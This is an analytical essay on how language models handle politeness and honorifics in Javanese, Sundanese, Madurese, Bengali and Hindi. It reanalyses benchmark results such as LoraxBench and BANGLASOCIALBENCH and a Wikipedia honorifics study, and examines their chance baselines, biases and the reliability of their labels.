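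Most of the evidence comes from *LoraxBench*, which covers Indonesian and 19 local languages. Paid native speakers translated existing Indonesian test items, and other native speakers reviewed the translations. Three languages in the benchmark have both a formal and a casual version: *krama* and *ngoko* for Javanese, *lemes* and *loma* for Sundanese, and *engghi ethen* and *enja'iya* for Madurese. Sundanese has over 30 million speakers in West Java, and estimates for Madurese range from 7 to 17 million. Two versions per language is a simplification, since Sundanese alone has six registers, but *LoraxBench* notes that few people are fluent in all of them.

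There are six tasks:

- causal reasoning: choosing the likelier of two causes or effects (365 items)
- inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (1,446)
- reading comprehension: finding an answer in a passage (564)
- open questions: answering nearly the same questions without the passage (558)
- translation into Indonesian (251)
- cultural knowledge: choosing the right continuation of a sentence about Indonesian customs (510)

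None of them checks whether the model replies politely. Many items are also encyclopedia or news sentences put into polite words, which are not much like the messages a polite person would type.

### How far apart the registers are

The team gives one sentence in all six versions: "After a battle against the Romans, Muawiyah and his soldiers were victorious."

| | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese | *Sawise tarung nglawan wong-wong Romawi, Muawiyah karo prajurite iso menang.* | *Sasampunipun perang nglawan tiyang-tiyang Romawi, Muawiyah lan prajuritipun kasil menang.* |
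| Sundanese | *Sanggeus perang ngalawan Romawi, Muawiyah jeung pasukan meunang.* | *Saatos tarung ngalawan jalmi-jalmi Romawi, Muawiyah sarta soldadu na junun kenging.* |
| Madurese | *Semarena tarong ngelaben oreng-oreng Romawi, Muawiyah ben prajuritta hasel menang.* | *Saampon atokar bhleben reng-oreng Romawi, Muawiyah ben prajuritnah ahasel menang.* |

Only four of the ten Javanese words are the same in both versions, and two of those are names. Across the translated text, 59% of the formal Javanese vocabulary also occurs in the casual vocabulary, compared with 71% for Sundanese and 50% for Madurese.

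These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of respect, because some of the differences are translators' choices. A ngoko speaker could use either *perang* or *tarung* to describe fighting. In Madurese, *oreng-oreng* and *reng-oreng* are variants of one word, as are *hasel* and *ahasel*. Many Indonesian languages have no widely used standard spelling, so two translators may spell the same word differently.

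### What writing politely costs

The team tested four of Google's Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and 17 open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a retest on 2026 models.

According to the *LoraxBench* paper, all models handled casual Javanese better on all tasks, while Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. The scores in its appendix are less consistent than this summary suggests for Javanese and more consistent for the other two. The table counts the models that scored higher on the casual version, then those that scored higher on the formal one, and leaves out ties. Two of the tasks have scores for only 20 models.

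| Casual higher – formal higher | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 15–6 | 16–4 | 18–2 |
| Inference | 18–1 | 3–17 | 17–2 |
| Reading comprehension | 16–5 | 12–9 | 17–4 |
| Open questions | 18–3 | 13–8 | 17–4 |
| Translation | 18–2 | 2–18 | 2–18 |
| Cultural knowledge | 15–4 | 14–5 | 9–9 |
| All tasks | 100–21 | 60–61 | 80–39 |

Models did better in casual Javanese than in krama in 100 of 124 comparisons, and many of the exceptions mean little. All six models that did better in krama on causal reasoning scored below 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two exceptions in translation, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are more interesting because they are strong models.

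The average cost of krama ranges from 0.9 points on open questions to 3.2 points on inference. Some models lose much more. Qwen2.5 7B falls from 64.7% to 54.2% on inference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 75.1% to 67.7% on cultural knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, does better in ngoko on three tasks and in krama on the other three:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash: casual / formal | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
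|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning, % | 91.8 / 90.4 | 89.6 / 88.5 | 76.2 / 73.2 |
| Inference, % | 83.1 / 81.3 | 82.1 / 82.4 | 70.9 / 71.2 |
| Reading comprehension, % | 74.1 / 74.2 | 68.7 / 68.3 | 73.4 / 73.9 |
| Open questions, % | 16.5 / 15.5 | 15.8 / 15.1 | 11.6 / 10.3 |
| Translation, chrF++ | 85.5 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 88.2 | 75.9 / 81.9 |
| Cultural knowledge, % | 77.3 / 78.4 | 81.4 / 78.8 | 63.3 / 65.9 |

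Its largest Javanese gap is 1.8 points, and its gap on causal reasoning is five questions out of 365. Language matters far more than register. This model scores almost 16 points lower when the causal reasoning questions are in casual Madurese instead of casual Javanese.

The open-question scores are the least trustworthy, because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the expected wording. If the expected answer to a krama question is *selangkung* ("twenty-five"), a model that answers with the ngoko word *selawe* gets no credit, even though the number is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores below the older Gemini 1.5 Flash on these questions (16.5% against 26.8% in ngoko), so the scores may depend on phrasing as much as on knowledge.

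The 100 wins for casual Javanese are also weaker evidence than they seem, since every model was tested on the same translations. If some of the krama translations were clumsy, most models would score lower on them. The dictionary sentences that Farhansyah and colleagues used provide an independent check because they were originally written in Javanese. All seven models in that study translated ngoko into Indonesian better than krama. GPT-4o, for example, scored about five BLEU points higher from ngoko. The Javanese gap is therefore probably real, though small.

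### Is scarce training text the reason?

*LoraxBench* argues that models handle ngoko better because it is the everyday variety, so models have more text in it to learn from. The best figures on this come from Farhansyah and colleagues, who compared the speech levels in their own collection with those in nine other Javanese corpora. Five of the ten corpora are shown here.

| Corpus | Entries | Ngoko, % | Krama and krama alus, % | Entropy |
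|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unggah-Ungguh | 4,024 | 35.3 | 50.1 | 1.87 |
| Javanese Wikipedia | 37,335 | 89.2 | 7.9 | 0.64 |
| OSCAR (web text) | 105 | 95.2 | 3.8 | 0.31 |
| JV-ID-ASR (speech recognition) | 185,076 | 74.8 | 21.3 | 1.06 |
| Korpus-Nusantara (Jawa) | 1,000 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 0.73 |

Entropy measures how evenly a corpus is spread over the four levels:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of sentences at each level. H is 0 when every sentence is at the same level and 2 when all four levels are equally common. For Javanese Wikipedia, the four terms are 0.147 for ngoko, 0.150 for ngoko alus, 0.249 for krama and 0.096 for krama alus, which add up to about 0.64.

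Low entropy means that a corpus is lopsided, but it doesn't identify the dominant level. Korpus-Nusantara has entropy close to Wikipedia's, even though 90% of Korpus-Nusantara is polite. The share of krama is therefore more useful, and it is low in eight of the nine outside corpora. Wikipedia has only about 2,900 entries in the two krama levels combined.

That is a small share, and the total is also small. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language technology for Indonesia, reports that the Javanese Wikipedia had less than 50 MB of articles and the Italian one more than 3 GB, although the two languages have similar numbers of speakers.

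The figures fit the explanation, but they are indirect evidence. These corpora are not the training data of the tested models, and the OSCAR sample is far too small to represent the web. Farhansyah and colleagues also do not say how they labelled the outside corpora. One corpus has 185,076 entries, so they presumably used a program, which may have made mistakes on text unlike the dictionary sentences.

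### What automatic collection misses

Krama could be scarce because people seldom write it or because the programs that gather web text fail to recognise it. Aji and colleagues provide evidence on both possibilities.

They report that fewer and fewer Javanese speakers can use krama. Many people now prefer Indonesian for formal situations, and those who move to a city tend to keep using ngoko and pass it on to their children. This makes the gap matter less in practice, since a Javanese speaker who wants to be formal with a chatbot may write in Indonesian, which models generally handle better.

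Their experiment on language identification addresses the second possibility. Developers who collect text from the web decide what to keep using language identifiers, which are programs that guess what language a text is in. The researchers asked native speakers to translate 29 simple sentences into three regional varieties of ngoko and into krama, then ran three identifiers in common use at the time on the translations. The table shows how many of the 29 sentences each identifier labelled as Javanese with its first guess.

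| Identifier | Western ngoko | Central ngoko | Eastern ngoko | Krama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| FastText | 2 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| CLD3 | 22 | 24 | 16 | 26 |

In this experiment, two identifiers recognised krama as well as central ngoko, and the third recognised it better. The results therefore do not support the claim that ngoko is easier to identify, for which *LoraxBench* cites them as evidence. The identifiers mostly missed the western and eastern varieties, which use different everyday words. "How", for example, is *piye* in central ngoko, *priwe* in the west and *yo'opo* in the east.

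If a developer had used FastText to collect Javanese text from equal amounts of similar sentences in central and western ngoko, the resulting dataset would have had more than five times as much central as western text. A model trained on it would have had little western text to learn from. Aji and colleagues attribute the difference to the identifiers' training on Javanese Wikipedia, which they say is written in central ngoko or krama.

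The experiment used only 29 sentences and identifiers from 2022 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current data collection. It does show that automatic filters can unintentionally remove a variety. But these filters favoured krama over two kinds of ngoko, so they do not explain why krama is scarce. The decline in its use seems a better explanation.

### Why Sundanese and Madurese don't fit

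The two Sundanese registers are almost exactly tied, at 60 wins to 61. If the amount of text decides which register a model reads better, casual Sundanese should have an advantage too, because the Sundanese Wikipedia is also in the casual register. *LoraxBench* suggests that Sundanese and Madurese speakers use their formal registers more often than Javanese speakers use krama, including online, so models see plenty of both registers. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't count how much Sundanese or Madurese text is in each register.

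Even if the suggestion is right, it cannot explain why the results depend so much on the task, since a model has seen the same amount of formal text in a language whichever task it is doing. For Sundanese, 18 of 20 models translate the formal version better, while 16 of 21 do better on causal reasoning in the casual one. The Madurese results are more surprising because the translation items are premises from the inference task, yet nearly all the models translate the formal version better and do inference better in the casual one.

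The wording of the translations may explain much of this. In the Sundanese example above, the formal version has "his soldiers", like the Indonesian original (*tentaranya*), while the casual version has only *pasukan*, "troops". *Pasukan* is also an Indonesian word, so a model could reasonably keep it, but it would lose points for not matching the original. If the formal translators generally stayed closer to the Indonesian, their sentences would be easier to translate back, however familiar the models were with polite Sundanese. The effect could be large. Formal Sundanese leads casual Sundanese by an average of 4.6 points in translation, more than ngoko's average lead over krama on any task.

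Gemini 1.5 Pro's results also suggest that the origin of the sentences matters. Both research teams tested it on translation into Indonesian. On the Javanese originals, it scored 58.4 chrF++ from ngoko and 55.8 from krama. On the *LoraxBench* sentences, which translators had produced from Indonesian, it scored 80.8 from ngoko and 84.5 from krama. These scores are much higher, and krama now scores above ngoko. Differences in subject matter may account for some of this, but a gap of a few points between registers can't be attributed to training text alone.

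The training-text explanation therefore remains a conjecture for all three languages. It has some support in Javanese, where the corpora contain little krama and two separate sets of sentences show a gap. For Sundanese and Madurese, nobody seems to have published a count of how much formal and casual text exists, which is the first thing needed to test the explanation.

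## Bengali: choosing among three words for "you"

To show respect, a Bengali speaker changes only the word for "you" and the verb ending, whereas a Javanese speaker may replace most of the sentence. Bengali has three words for "you": *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*. Snigdha (2022), in *Representation of Social Class and Hierarchy in Bangla Address Terms*, recorded a man called Farhad using all three in one day at a university. ("Bangla" is another name for Bengali.) A senior professor addressed him by first name and as *tumi*, and Farhad replied with *apni* and "sir". He and a colleague of his own age called each other *tumi*, and he and a close friend used *tui*.

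*Apni* is the respectful form, used for elders, superiors and strangers. *Tumi* is for equals and for juniors whom the speaker treats politely. *Tui* is for intimates and children. The verb has to match the pronoun, so "Will you come tomorrow?" is *Apni ki kalke ashben?*, *Tumi ki kalke ashbe?* or *Tui ki kalke ashbi?* Speakers often drop the pronoun, and then only the verb ending shows the level of respect.

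Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl wants to ask her thirty-year-old neighbour, Rahim, "Will you come tomorrow?" She would say *Rahim bhai, apni ki kalke ashben?*, adding *bhai* ("brother") because he is older than she is. Her grandfather, who is older than Rahim, would say *Rahim, tumi ki kalke ashbe?* The girl would sound cheeky if she used her grandfather's sentence, and he would sound oddly distant if he used hers.

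Setting and class can override age. *The delay in Bangla polite pronoun acquisition* (Roy, 2024) gives the example of a couple who work together and call each other *apni* at the office and *tumi* at home. According to Snigdha, upper-class speakers call working-class people *tumi* or *tui* whatever their age, and get *apni* in return.

### Kinship terms for strangers

Calling an older person by name alone is usually rude, so Bengali speakers use kinship terms, even for strangers. They call a male stranger *bhai*, *chacha* or *dadu* (brother, uncle or grandfather) and a female stranger *apa*, *chachi* or *dadi* (sister, aunt or grandmother), depending on how old the person looks. Snigdha reports that the English words "uncle" and "aunty" are now more common for strangers.

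The right term can also depend on religion and the side of the family. Michigan State University's *Kinship Terms in Bangla* explains that English "aunt" covers four relatives whom Bengali speakers address differently. Hindus and Muslims have different words for many of them. The table gives some common terms from Snigdha's much longer list.

| Relative | Muslim families | Hindu families |
|---|---|---|
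| Father's sister | *fupu* | *pishi* |
| Mother's sister | *khala* | *mashi* |
| Elder sister | *apa* | *didi* |
| Elder brother | *bhai* | *dada* |
| Father's father | *dada* | *thakurdada* |

The word *dada* is a trap for learners, since it can mean an elder brother or a grandfather.

### What the benchmark asks

Sijan and colleagues released *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* in March 2026. It has 1,719 items. The answer is a pronoun in 590 of them, a kinship term or title in 392, the customary thing to say or do in another 392, and the solution to a family-tree puzzle in 345. Six lifelong residents of Bangladesh, four Muslim and two Hindu, worked on the items. Two people labelled each item independently, and the team dropped about 13% of the drafts as ambiguous or poorly grounded in the culture.

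Every prompt is in Bengali. A pronoun item describes a scene in one sentence, such as a young nurse asking a middle-aged doctor about a dose, and the model answers with the letter for *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*. The scenes vary in setting, the speakers' relative ages and genders, tone, and the purpose of the remark. In some scenes, two norms conflict. For example, when a teenage boy tells an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes, the cobbler's age favours *apni* but his class favours *tumi*.

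The annotators' overall kappa was 0.82, but agreement was lower on the pronoun items, where kappa for the best answer ranged from 0.64 for everyday social scenes to 0.79 for hospital scenes. If the three pronouns were about equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that two annotators made the same first choice about 76% of the time. They later settled their differences by discussion. Nobody gave the finished test to other native speakers, so it has no native-speaker baseline, and a model that misses one scene in six may not do much worse than native speakers.

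### Scores, and what counts as chance

All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published a retest on 2026 models. Sijan and colleagues report address-term scores from 46.2% to 81.2%, but these combine pronouns with kinship terms and titles. The two middle columns below separate them.

| Correct, % | All address terms | Pronouns | Kinship terms and titles | Social customs |
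|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 83.2 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.2 | 81.7 | 67.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 73.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.0 | 73.1 | 55.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.8 | 72.9 | 52.6 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.2 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 81.5 |
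| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 66.3 | 38.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 42.8 |

The middle columns are calculated from the paper's statistical appendix, which lists how many errors each model would make in the smallest setting, the hospital, if its errors were spread evenly across scenes. The hospital has 50 of the 590 scenes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the expected number is 7.29, so it made 7.29 × 590 / 50, or 86, errors in total and got 504 scenes right. Its combined score implies 797 right answers out of 982, so the other 293 must be for kinship terms and titles.

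The models compare differently when pronouns are scored separately. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, ties with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the best pronoun score and falls behind only on kinship terms and titles. Claude Sonnet 4 beats the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 by almost 14 points overall, but by only one item out of 590 on pronouns.

The chance score of 42.2% for pronouns comes from 433 scenes with one acceptable answer, where a random choice among three is right a third of the time, and 157 scenes with two, where it is right two thirds of the time:

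(433/590) × (1/3) + (157/590) × (2/3) ≈ 0.245 + 0.177 = 42.2%

Setting the best model's 81.2% against this figure would be a mistake, because 392 of the 982 address-term items are four-option questions, on which guessing earns only 25%. Chance for the whole set is therefore lower:

(590 × 0.422 + 392 × 0.25) / 982 ≈ 35.3%

The 42.2% figure should be compared with the models' pronoun scores, which range from 60.5% to 85.6%. Llama 3 8B scores well above chance on pronouns but shows no measurable knowledge of kinship terms and titles, where it scores 24.7%. Its combined score of 46.2%, which looks a little better than chance, obscures this difference.

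Even 42.2% may be too low a baseline. It assumes random guessing among the three words, but a model could answer *tumi* every time. *Tumi* is the middle form, so it is probably one of the two accepted answers in nearly all of the 157 scenes. If it were also the only right answer in a third of the other 433, a model that always answered *tumi* would score about 51%.

Social-customs scores range from 42.8% to 86.7% in the paper's table, but from 46.7% to 89.5% in its text. The family-tree puzzles test logic more than politeness, and scores on them range from 31.9% to 92.5%.

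### Too polite, above all to the young

Sijan and colleagues found that most of the twelve models chose pronouns that were too polite significantly more often than pronouns that were not polite enough, and the second error was rare in all twelve. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often used *apni* where Bangladeshis would say *tumi* or *tui*. The lean towards *apni* seems real, because the models had many chances to be too casual: in about a third of the scenes, someone younger addresses an elder. When models write Javanese, they lean the other way, towards casual forms.

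The researchers also tested whether errors depended on each feature of the scene. For all twelve models, errors depended on relative age and setting. They were most common when an elder addressed someone younger and in informal settings, and less common when the younger person was speaking or the setting was an office or university. Gender did not matter for any model. The purpose of the remark mattered only for Llama 3.3 70B, but a few weak results like this are expected by chance across 60 such tests.

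Sijan and colleagues take the pattern as evidence of weak reasoning about social power, but a general preference for *apni* could explain it more simply. A model with that preference would go wrong wherever *apni* is wrong, mostly when adults talk to children or friends talk to each other. The concentration of errors and the over-politeness may therefore have the same cause. The results for tone also fit this explanation, since tone affected the errors of only two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B.

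People also lean towards *apni* when they are unsure. The Daily Star's *How to Address Whom in Bangla*, an etiquette column from Bangladesh, advises readers in doubt to be respectful or trust their own judgement. Choosing *apni* can be sensible when an insult is worse than sounding stiff. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 70% chance that *tumi* is right and a 30% chance that *apni* is, and considers an insult three times as bad as sounding stiff. The expected harm is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for *tumi* and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for *apni*, so *apni* is the better choice even though it is probably the wrong word.

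This only partly excuses the models, because the prompts ask how people conventionally address each other, not which word is safest, and many of the scenes leave little room for doubt. A mother talking to her teenage son has no reason to use *apni*. Being too formal is also a problem, since The Daily Star points out that *apni* keeps people at a distance. A reading tutor that calls a seven-year-old *apni* won't insult anyone, but it will sound stiff and impersonal.

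### Certainty where two forms are acceptable

Bengali speakers often can't say which pronoun is right. The Daily Star says either *apni* or *tumi* might do for someone a year or two older than the speaker, and suggests asking that person. To find out whether models are similarly uncertain, Sijan and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the answers of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, both Llamas, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3.1.

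A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or letter. The researchers kept only the letters that stood for the three pronouns and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ exp(ℓ_c′)

Here ℓ_c is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to letter c, and the sum runs over the available letters. If a model gives 0.90 to the letter for *apni*, 0.05 to the letter for *tumi* and the rest to irrelevant words, *apni* gets 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95.

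In five of the six models, the most probable pronoun had a median probability of 1.00 in the 157 scenes with two acceptable answers, the same as in the scenes with one. In the sixth, Llama 3 8B, the median was 0.54. Llama 3 8B is also the worst of the twelve models at choosing pronouns, so its low median may be due more to that general difficulty than to the scenes having two acceptable answers.

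Sijan and colleagues conclude that the models don't reflect the variation that human annotators accept. That is true of the models' probabilities, but it is less clear that the probabilities are wrong. The prompt asks for one letter, so a model can give *tumi* nearly all the probability as the best answer even if it would rate *apni* acceptable when asked. Whether this is overconfidence depends on how many native speakers would choose each word, and two annotators per scene are too few to tell. Near-certainty would be about right if 95 out of 100 would say *tumi*, but badly off if only 55 would.

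The extreme certainty probably has little to do with Bengali in particular. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares models before and after training on example answers. In one set of multiple-choice results, Llama 3.1 got 44.6% right both before and after, but the training made it more confident, which raised its calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.026 to 0.161.

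This certainty means that running the same prompt again is unlikely to produce a different pronoun. A novelist who asks for ten versions of a conversation between new colleagues may get the same pronoun in all ten.

### Muslim terms for Hindu relatives

One group of kinship questions gives a name, such as the recognisably Hindu Arnab Roy, and asks what he would call his father's sister. The right answer is *pishi*, and the other options are *mashi*, *khala* and *fupu*. Other versions state the person's religion or let the model supply its own word. The team balanced Hindu and Muslim prompts, so an unbiased model should mistakenly give Muslim terms for Hindu prompts as often as Hindu terms for Muslim prompts.

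Eleven of the twelve models had a significant leaning, and according to Sijan and colleagues it was mostly towards Muslim terms for Hindu speakers. DeepSeek V3.1 made 51 mistakes in one direction and 5 in the other, GPT-4o 42 and 5, and Claude Sonnet 4 45 and 4. Only Gemma 3 12B had no clear leaning, with 10 and 14. (The caption of the table with these counts describes the directions the other way round, but the main text and the caption of the accompanying chart both say that Muslim terms replaced Hindu ones.)

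The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the models to answer according to Bangladeshi culture, and about nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim. A model that gives "Bangladeshi" more weight than the name "Arnab Roy" will use *fupu*. Repeating the questions with "Bengali" in place of "Bangladeshi", or with a setting in the Indian state of West Bengal, where most people are Hindu, would show how much the wording matters. The original answers would still be unacceptable, since Bangladeshi culture includes Hindus and the prompt made clear who was speaking.

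### Formal text or courtesy training?

Sijan and colleagues suggest that the models overuse *apni* because the Bengali in their training data is mostly formal or translated. An alternative explanation is that preference tuning rewards courtesy.

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from models that were never trained to be courteous. In *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?*, Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues (2023) had two early models, XGLM and BLOOM, continue short prompts in five languages, including Bengali. Both models leaned strongly towards formal writing when the prompt was neutral, so a formal lean can arise without any tuning.

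But text can be formal without using a respectful "you". One of the study's examples is a Bengali sentence about how hard it is not to be able to cry, which BLOOM continued as a news report about a tearful actress. The report is formal but addresses nobody. This problem weakens the training-text explanation in general, because newspapers and encyclopedias rarely use "you", while novels, plays and song lyrics often use *tumi* and *tui*. Bengali text could therefore be overwhelmingly formal and still contain more *tumi* than *apni*. Checking this would require counting the pronouns, and Sijan and colleagues give no count.

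Evidence from children gives some indirect support to the idea that learners overuse the forms they meet most. Roy tested 19 Bengali-speaking children aged two to six and found that they replaced respectful pronouns with ordinary ones, the opposite of what the models do. Children learn mainly from family talk, where respectful forms are rarer. Javanese also fits the idea. Models write it mostly in the casual level, which dominates Javanese text, even though they have presumably had the same courtesy training. But the Javanese evidence is weaker than it looks. Any of these models can produce *apni*, but a model may write casual Javanese because it can't produce krama, however polite its developers trained it to be.

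Running the same 590 scenes on a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and on the tuned version of that model would separate the two causes. Developers have published both versions of several models in the test, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The text is the cause if the base model already prefers *apni* as strongly as the tuned one, and tuning is the cause if the preference appears or grows with it. Base models are bad at following instructions, so comparing the probabilities they give to *ashben*, *ashbe* and *ashbi* at the end of a scene would work better than asking for a letter.

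Even if a test showed that tuning was responsible, it would not show which part of the tuning. Developers train models on sample conversations in which an assistant answers a stranger, and *apni* is the correct word for a stranger. A model could pick up the habit of using it from those conversations, before any rater had rewarded the model for courtesy. Testing the model again between the two stages would show which one was responsible. Nobody appears to have published either comparison for Bengali pronouns, so the cause remains open, though the evidence slightly favours the text.

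### Beyond choosing a letter

Bengali speakers can also avoid saying "you". The Daily Star columnist, unsure whether to use *apni* or *tumi*, spoke English to a private tutor for five years. In one of the benchmark's social-customs items, a passenger bargains with a rickshaw driver. The indirect option, "It would be better if it were a bit less", contains no pronoun and no verb form that would reveal one. Such a sentence is often the most tactful choice, but the pronoun items exclude it.

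The social-customs items have a different problem, because some of the wrong options are absurd. In one item, someone furious with a spouse in a market can wait until they get home, make a scene, or announce an anger level of 8 on a scale of 10. Choosing the first requires no knowledge of Bangladesh. Other items seem to have two good answers, though only one is scored as correct. In one of these, a person who doesn't want to visit the family village tomorrow can promise to go when time allows or promise to try, and both fit the custom of never refusing outright.

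Keeping to a pronoun is also harder than choosing it once, because a letter that opens with *apni* needs matching verbs throughout. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* reports that models mixed *apni* and *tumi* within a single document when they wrote formal applications and dialogues. The five models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did so well on the multiple-choice pronoun questions. Human raters gave the models' handling of register 2.15 out of 5, and 3.50 when the prompt spelled out the format. The paper doesn't report how many documents mixed the two pronouns, so the problem may be common or occasional.

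They then fine-tuned four small models on examples from a collection of 4,196 consistent Bengali texts, after which raters gave scores above 4.6. Much of that gain must come from basic competence, since one of the untrained models had answered a request for a leave application with gibberish. The collection is also mostly formal, with informal dialogues making up only 170 of its 2,008 topics, and the researchers describe Bengali as having two levels, leaving out *tui*. A model trained this way should write a better letter to a headmaster, but it may be even more inclined to address schoolchildren as *apni*.

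Finally, the benchmark covers one variety, the standard colloquial Bengali of Bangladesh. Speakers of Sylheti, Chittagonian or Rangpuri may use different pronouns and kinship terms, or use the same ones by different rules. Sijan and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can penalise an answer that would be right where one of those varieties is spoken. Many questions also specify an urban setting, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do in a village, where the rules about age and class may be different.

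## Bengali and Hindi: which people models refer to with respect

Bengali marks respect in its words for "he" and "she" as well as "you", so a writer has to choose a level of respect even when writing about someone rather than to them. It uses the same pronouns for men and women but distinguishes *tini*, for a respected person, from *se*, for anyone else. Hindi makes a similar distinction by using plural forms for one respected person, so the Hindi for "Gandhi was a freedom fighter" literally translates as "Gandhi were a freedom fighter".

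| | Respectful | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, "he/she wrote" | *tini likhechhen* | *se likhechhe* |
| Bengali, "his/her" | *tãr* | *tar* |
| Hindi, "he was" | *ve the* | *vah tha* |
| Hindi, "he/she did" | *unhone kiya* | *usne kiya* |

Almost every line of a biography contains a form that marks respect or its absence, so the author conveys one or the other, intentionally or not. A Bengali article that uses the non-honorific pronoun *se* for an elderly physicist is grammatical, but it sounds as if it were about a schoolboy. Some Hindi sentences avoid this. In *Gandhi ne sangharsh kiya* ("Gandhi struggled"), the verb agrees with *sangharsh* ("struggle") rather than with Gandhi, so it shows no level of respect, though the next verb usually does.

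Models can probably handle the grammar. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Urdu, whose grammar is very close to Hindi's, using pairs of sentences of which only one is correct. In one pair, "Sister was upset with me" ends in either the respectful *thin* or the plain *thi*. Llama 3 70B averaged 94.7% accuracy across ten areas of grammar, including honorifics. But the subject of that sentence is *behan ji*, in which *ji* already marks respect, so the model only has to make the verb match. In a biography, it also has to determine whether the person warrants respectful forms.

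### Whom Wikipedia honours

Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, studied that decision in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. Each article was about a single person, deity, animal or character, and nearly all were about people. GPT-4o labelled the first paragraph of each article as honorific or plain. It also labelled the subject's gender, age, reputation, cultural origin and a few other features.

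The researchers report the ratio of honorific to plain articles. For women in Hindi, this ratio is 2.12, so 67.9% of the articles (2.12 / 3.12) are honorific. The table converts the other ratios in the same way.

| Honorific articles, % | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| Men | 88.1 | 81.9 |
| Women | 84.6 | 67.9 |
| Over 60 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Not over 60 | 84.1 | 74.6 |

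Hindi Wikipedia uses plain forms for nearly one woman in three and fewer than one man in five. In Bengali, the gap between men and women is only 3.5 points. One sentence in the paper swaps the overall rates for the two languages, but its table of counts shows that the Bengali rate is higher.

Women in the sample might be younger than the men, or more often foreign, so Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression. This gives each characteristic a coefficient for its effect on the odds of an honorific, apparently with the other characteristics held constant. To compare two groups, subtract one coefficient from the other and take the exponential. For men and women in Hindi:

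exp(0.57 − (−0.15)) = exp(0.72) ≈ 2.1

A man's odds of an honorific are thus about twice those of a similar woman. The unadjusted ratio, 4.52 / 2.12, is also 2.1, so age, reputation and origin do not explain the gap. Occupation, which was not among the characteristics, might. If editors write about film actors of both sexes without honorifics, and a larger share of the women than of the men in the sample are film actors, some of the gap would be due to occupation rather than gender.

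| How many times higher the odds of an honorific are | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Famous rather than infamous | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| Over 60 rather than under 18 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Native rather than foreign | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Man rather than woman | 1.2 | 2.1 |

"Native" here means belonging to a population that speaks the language. The largest effects are the least certain, because only 83 Hindi subjects and 130 Bengali subjects were infamous, and about 65 in each language were under 18. The figures for gender and origin come from thousands of articles.

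The paper's examples are less convincing than its counts. Malala Yousafzai and the actress Rubina Ali get honorifics in Bengali and plain forms in Hindi, which the researchers present as evidence of gender bias. But both became famous as children, and Hindi editors may have kept the plain forms from articles written then. Two of the foreigners who get plain forms are Lord Lytton, a viceroy of British India, and R. E. Dyer, the officer responsible for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. Editors could be withholding respect from them because of their part in colonial rule rather than because they were foreign. A foreign chemist or novelist would make a better example.

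### How far to trust GPT-4o's labels

Two native speakers of each language checked 100 articles. They agreed almost perfectly with each other about honorifics, with a kappa of 0.97 in Hindi and 0.89 in Bengali. GPT-4o agreed with them on 93% of the Hindi articles (kappa 0.78) but only 85% of the Bengali ones (kappa 0.47). GPT-3.5 had a kappa below 0.2 in both languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance.

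Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors in Bengali were missed honorifics. The speakers agreed with at least 97% of its honorific labels, but it missed 15% of the articles that they labeled honorific. The instructions may be partly responsible. Respectful *tãra* ("they") differs from plain *tara* by one nasal mark, and according to the speakers' guidelines, writers also use the unmarked spelling respectfully. GPT-4o's prompt listed *tara* only as a plain form, so if an editor had left out the mark, GPT-4o could have treated the pronoun as plain when the speakers read it as respectful.

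Bengali's lead over Hindi is therefore probably larger than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much. The true rate should equal the labelled rate times precision, divided by recall. With the Bengali figures from the check, that gives

0.866 × 0.98 / 0.85 ≈ 0.998

This would mean that Bengali editors almost never use plain forms, but the speakers found them in roughly a tenth of the hundred articles they read. That sample is too small to correct the results for ten thousand articles.

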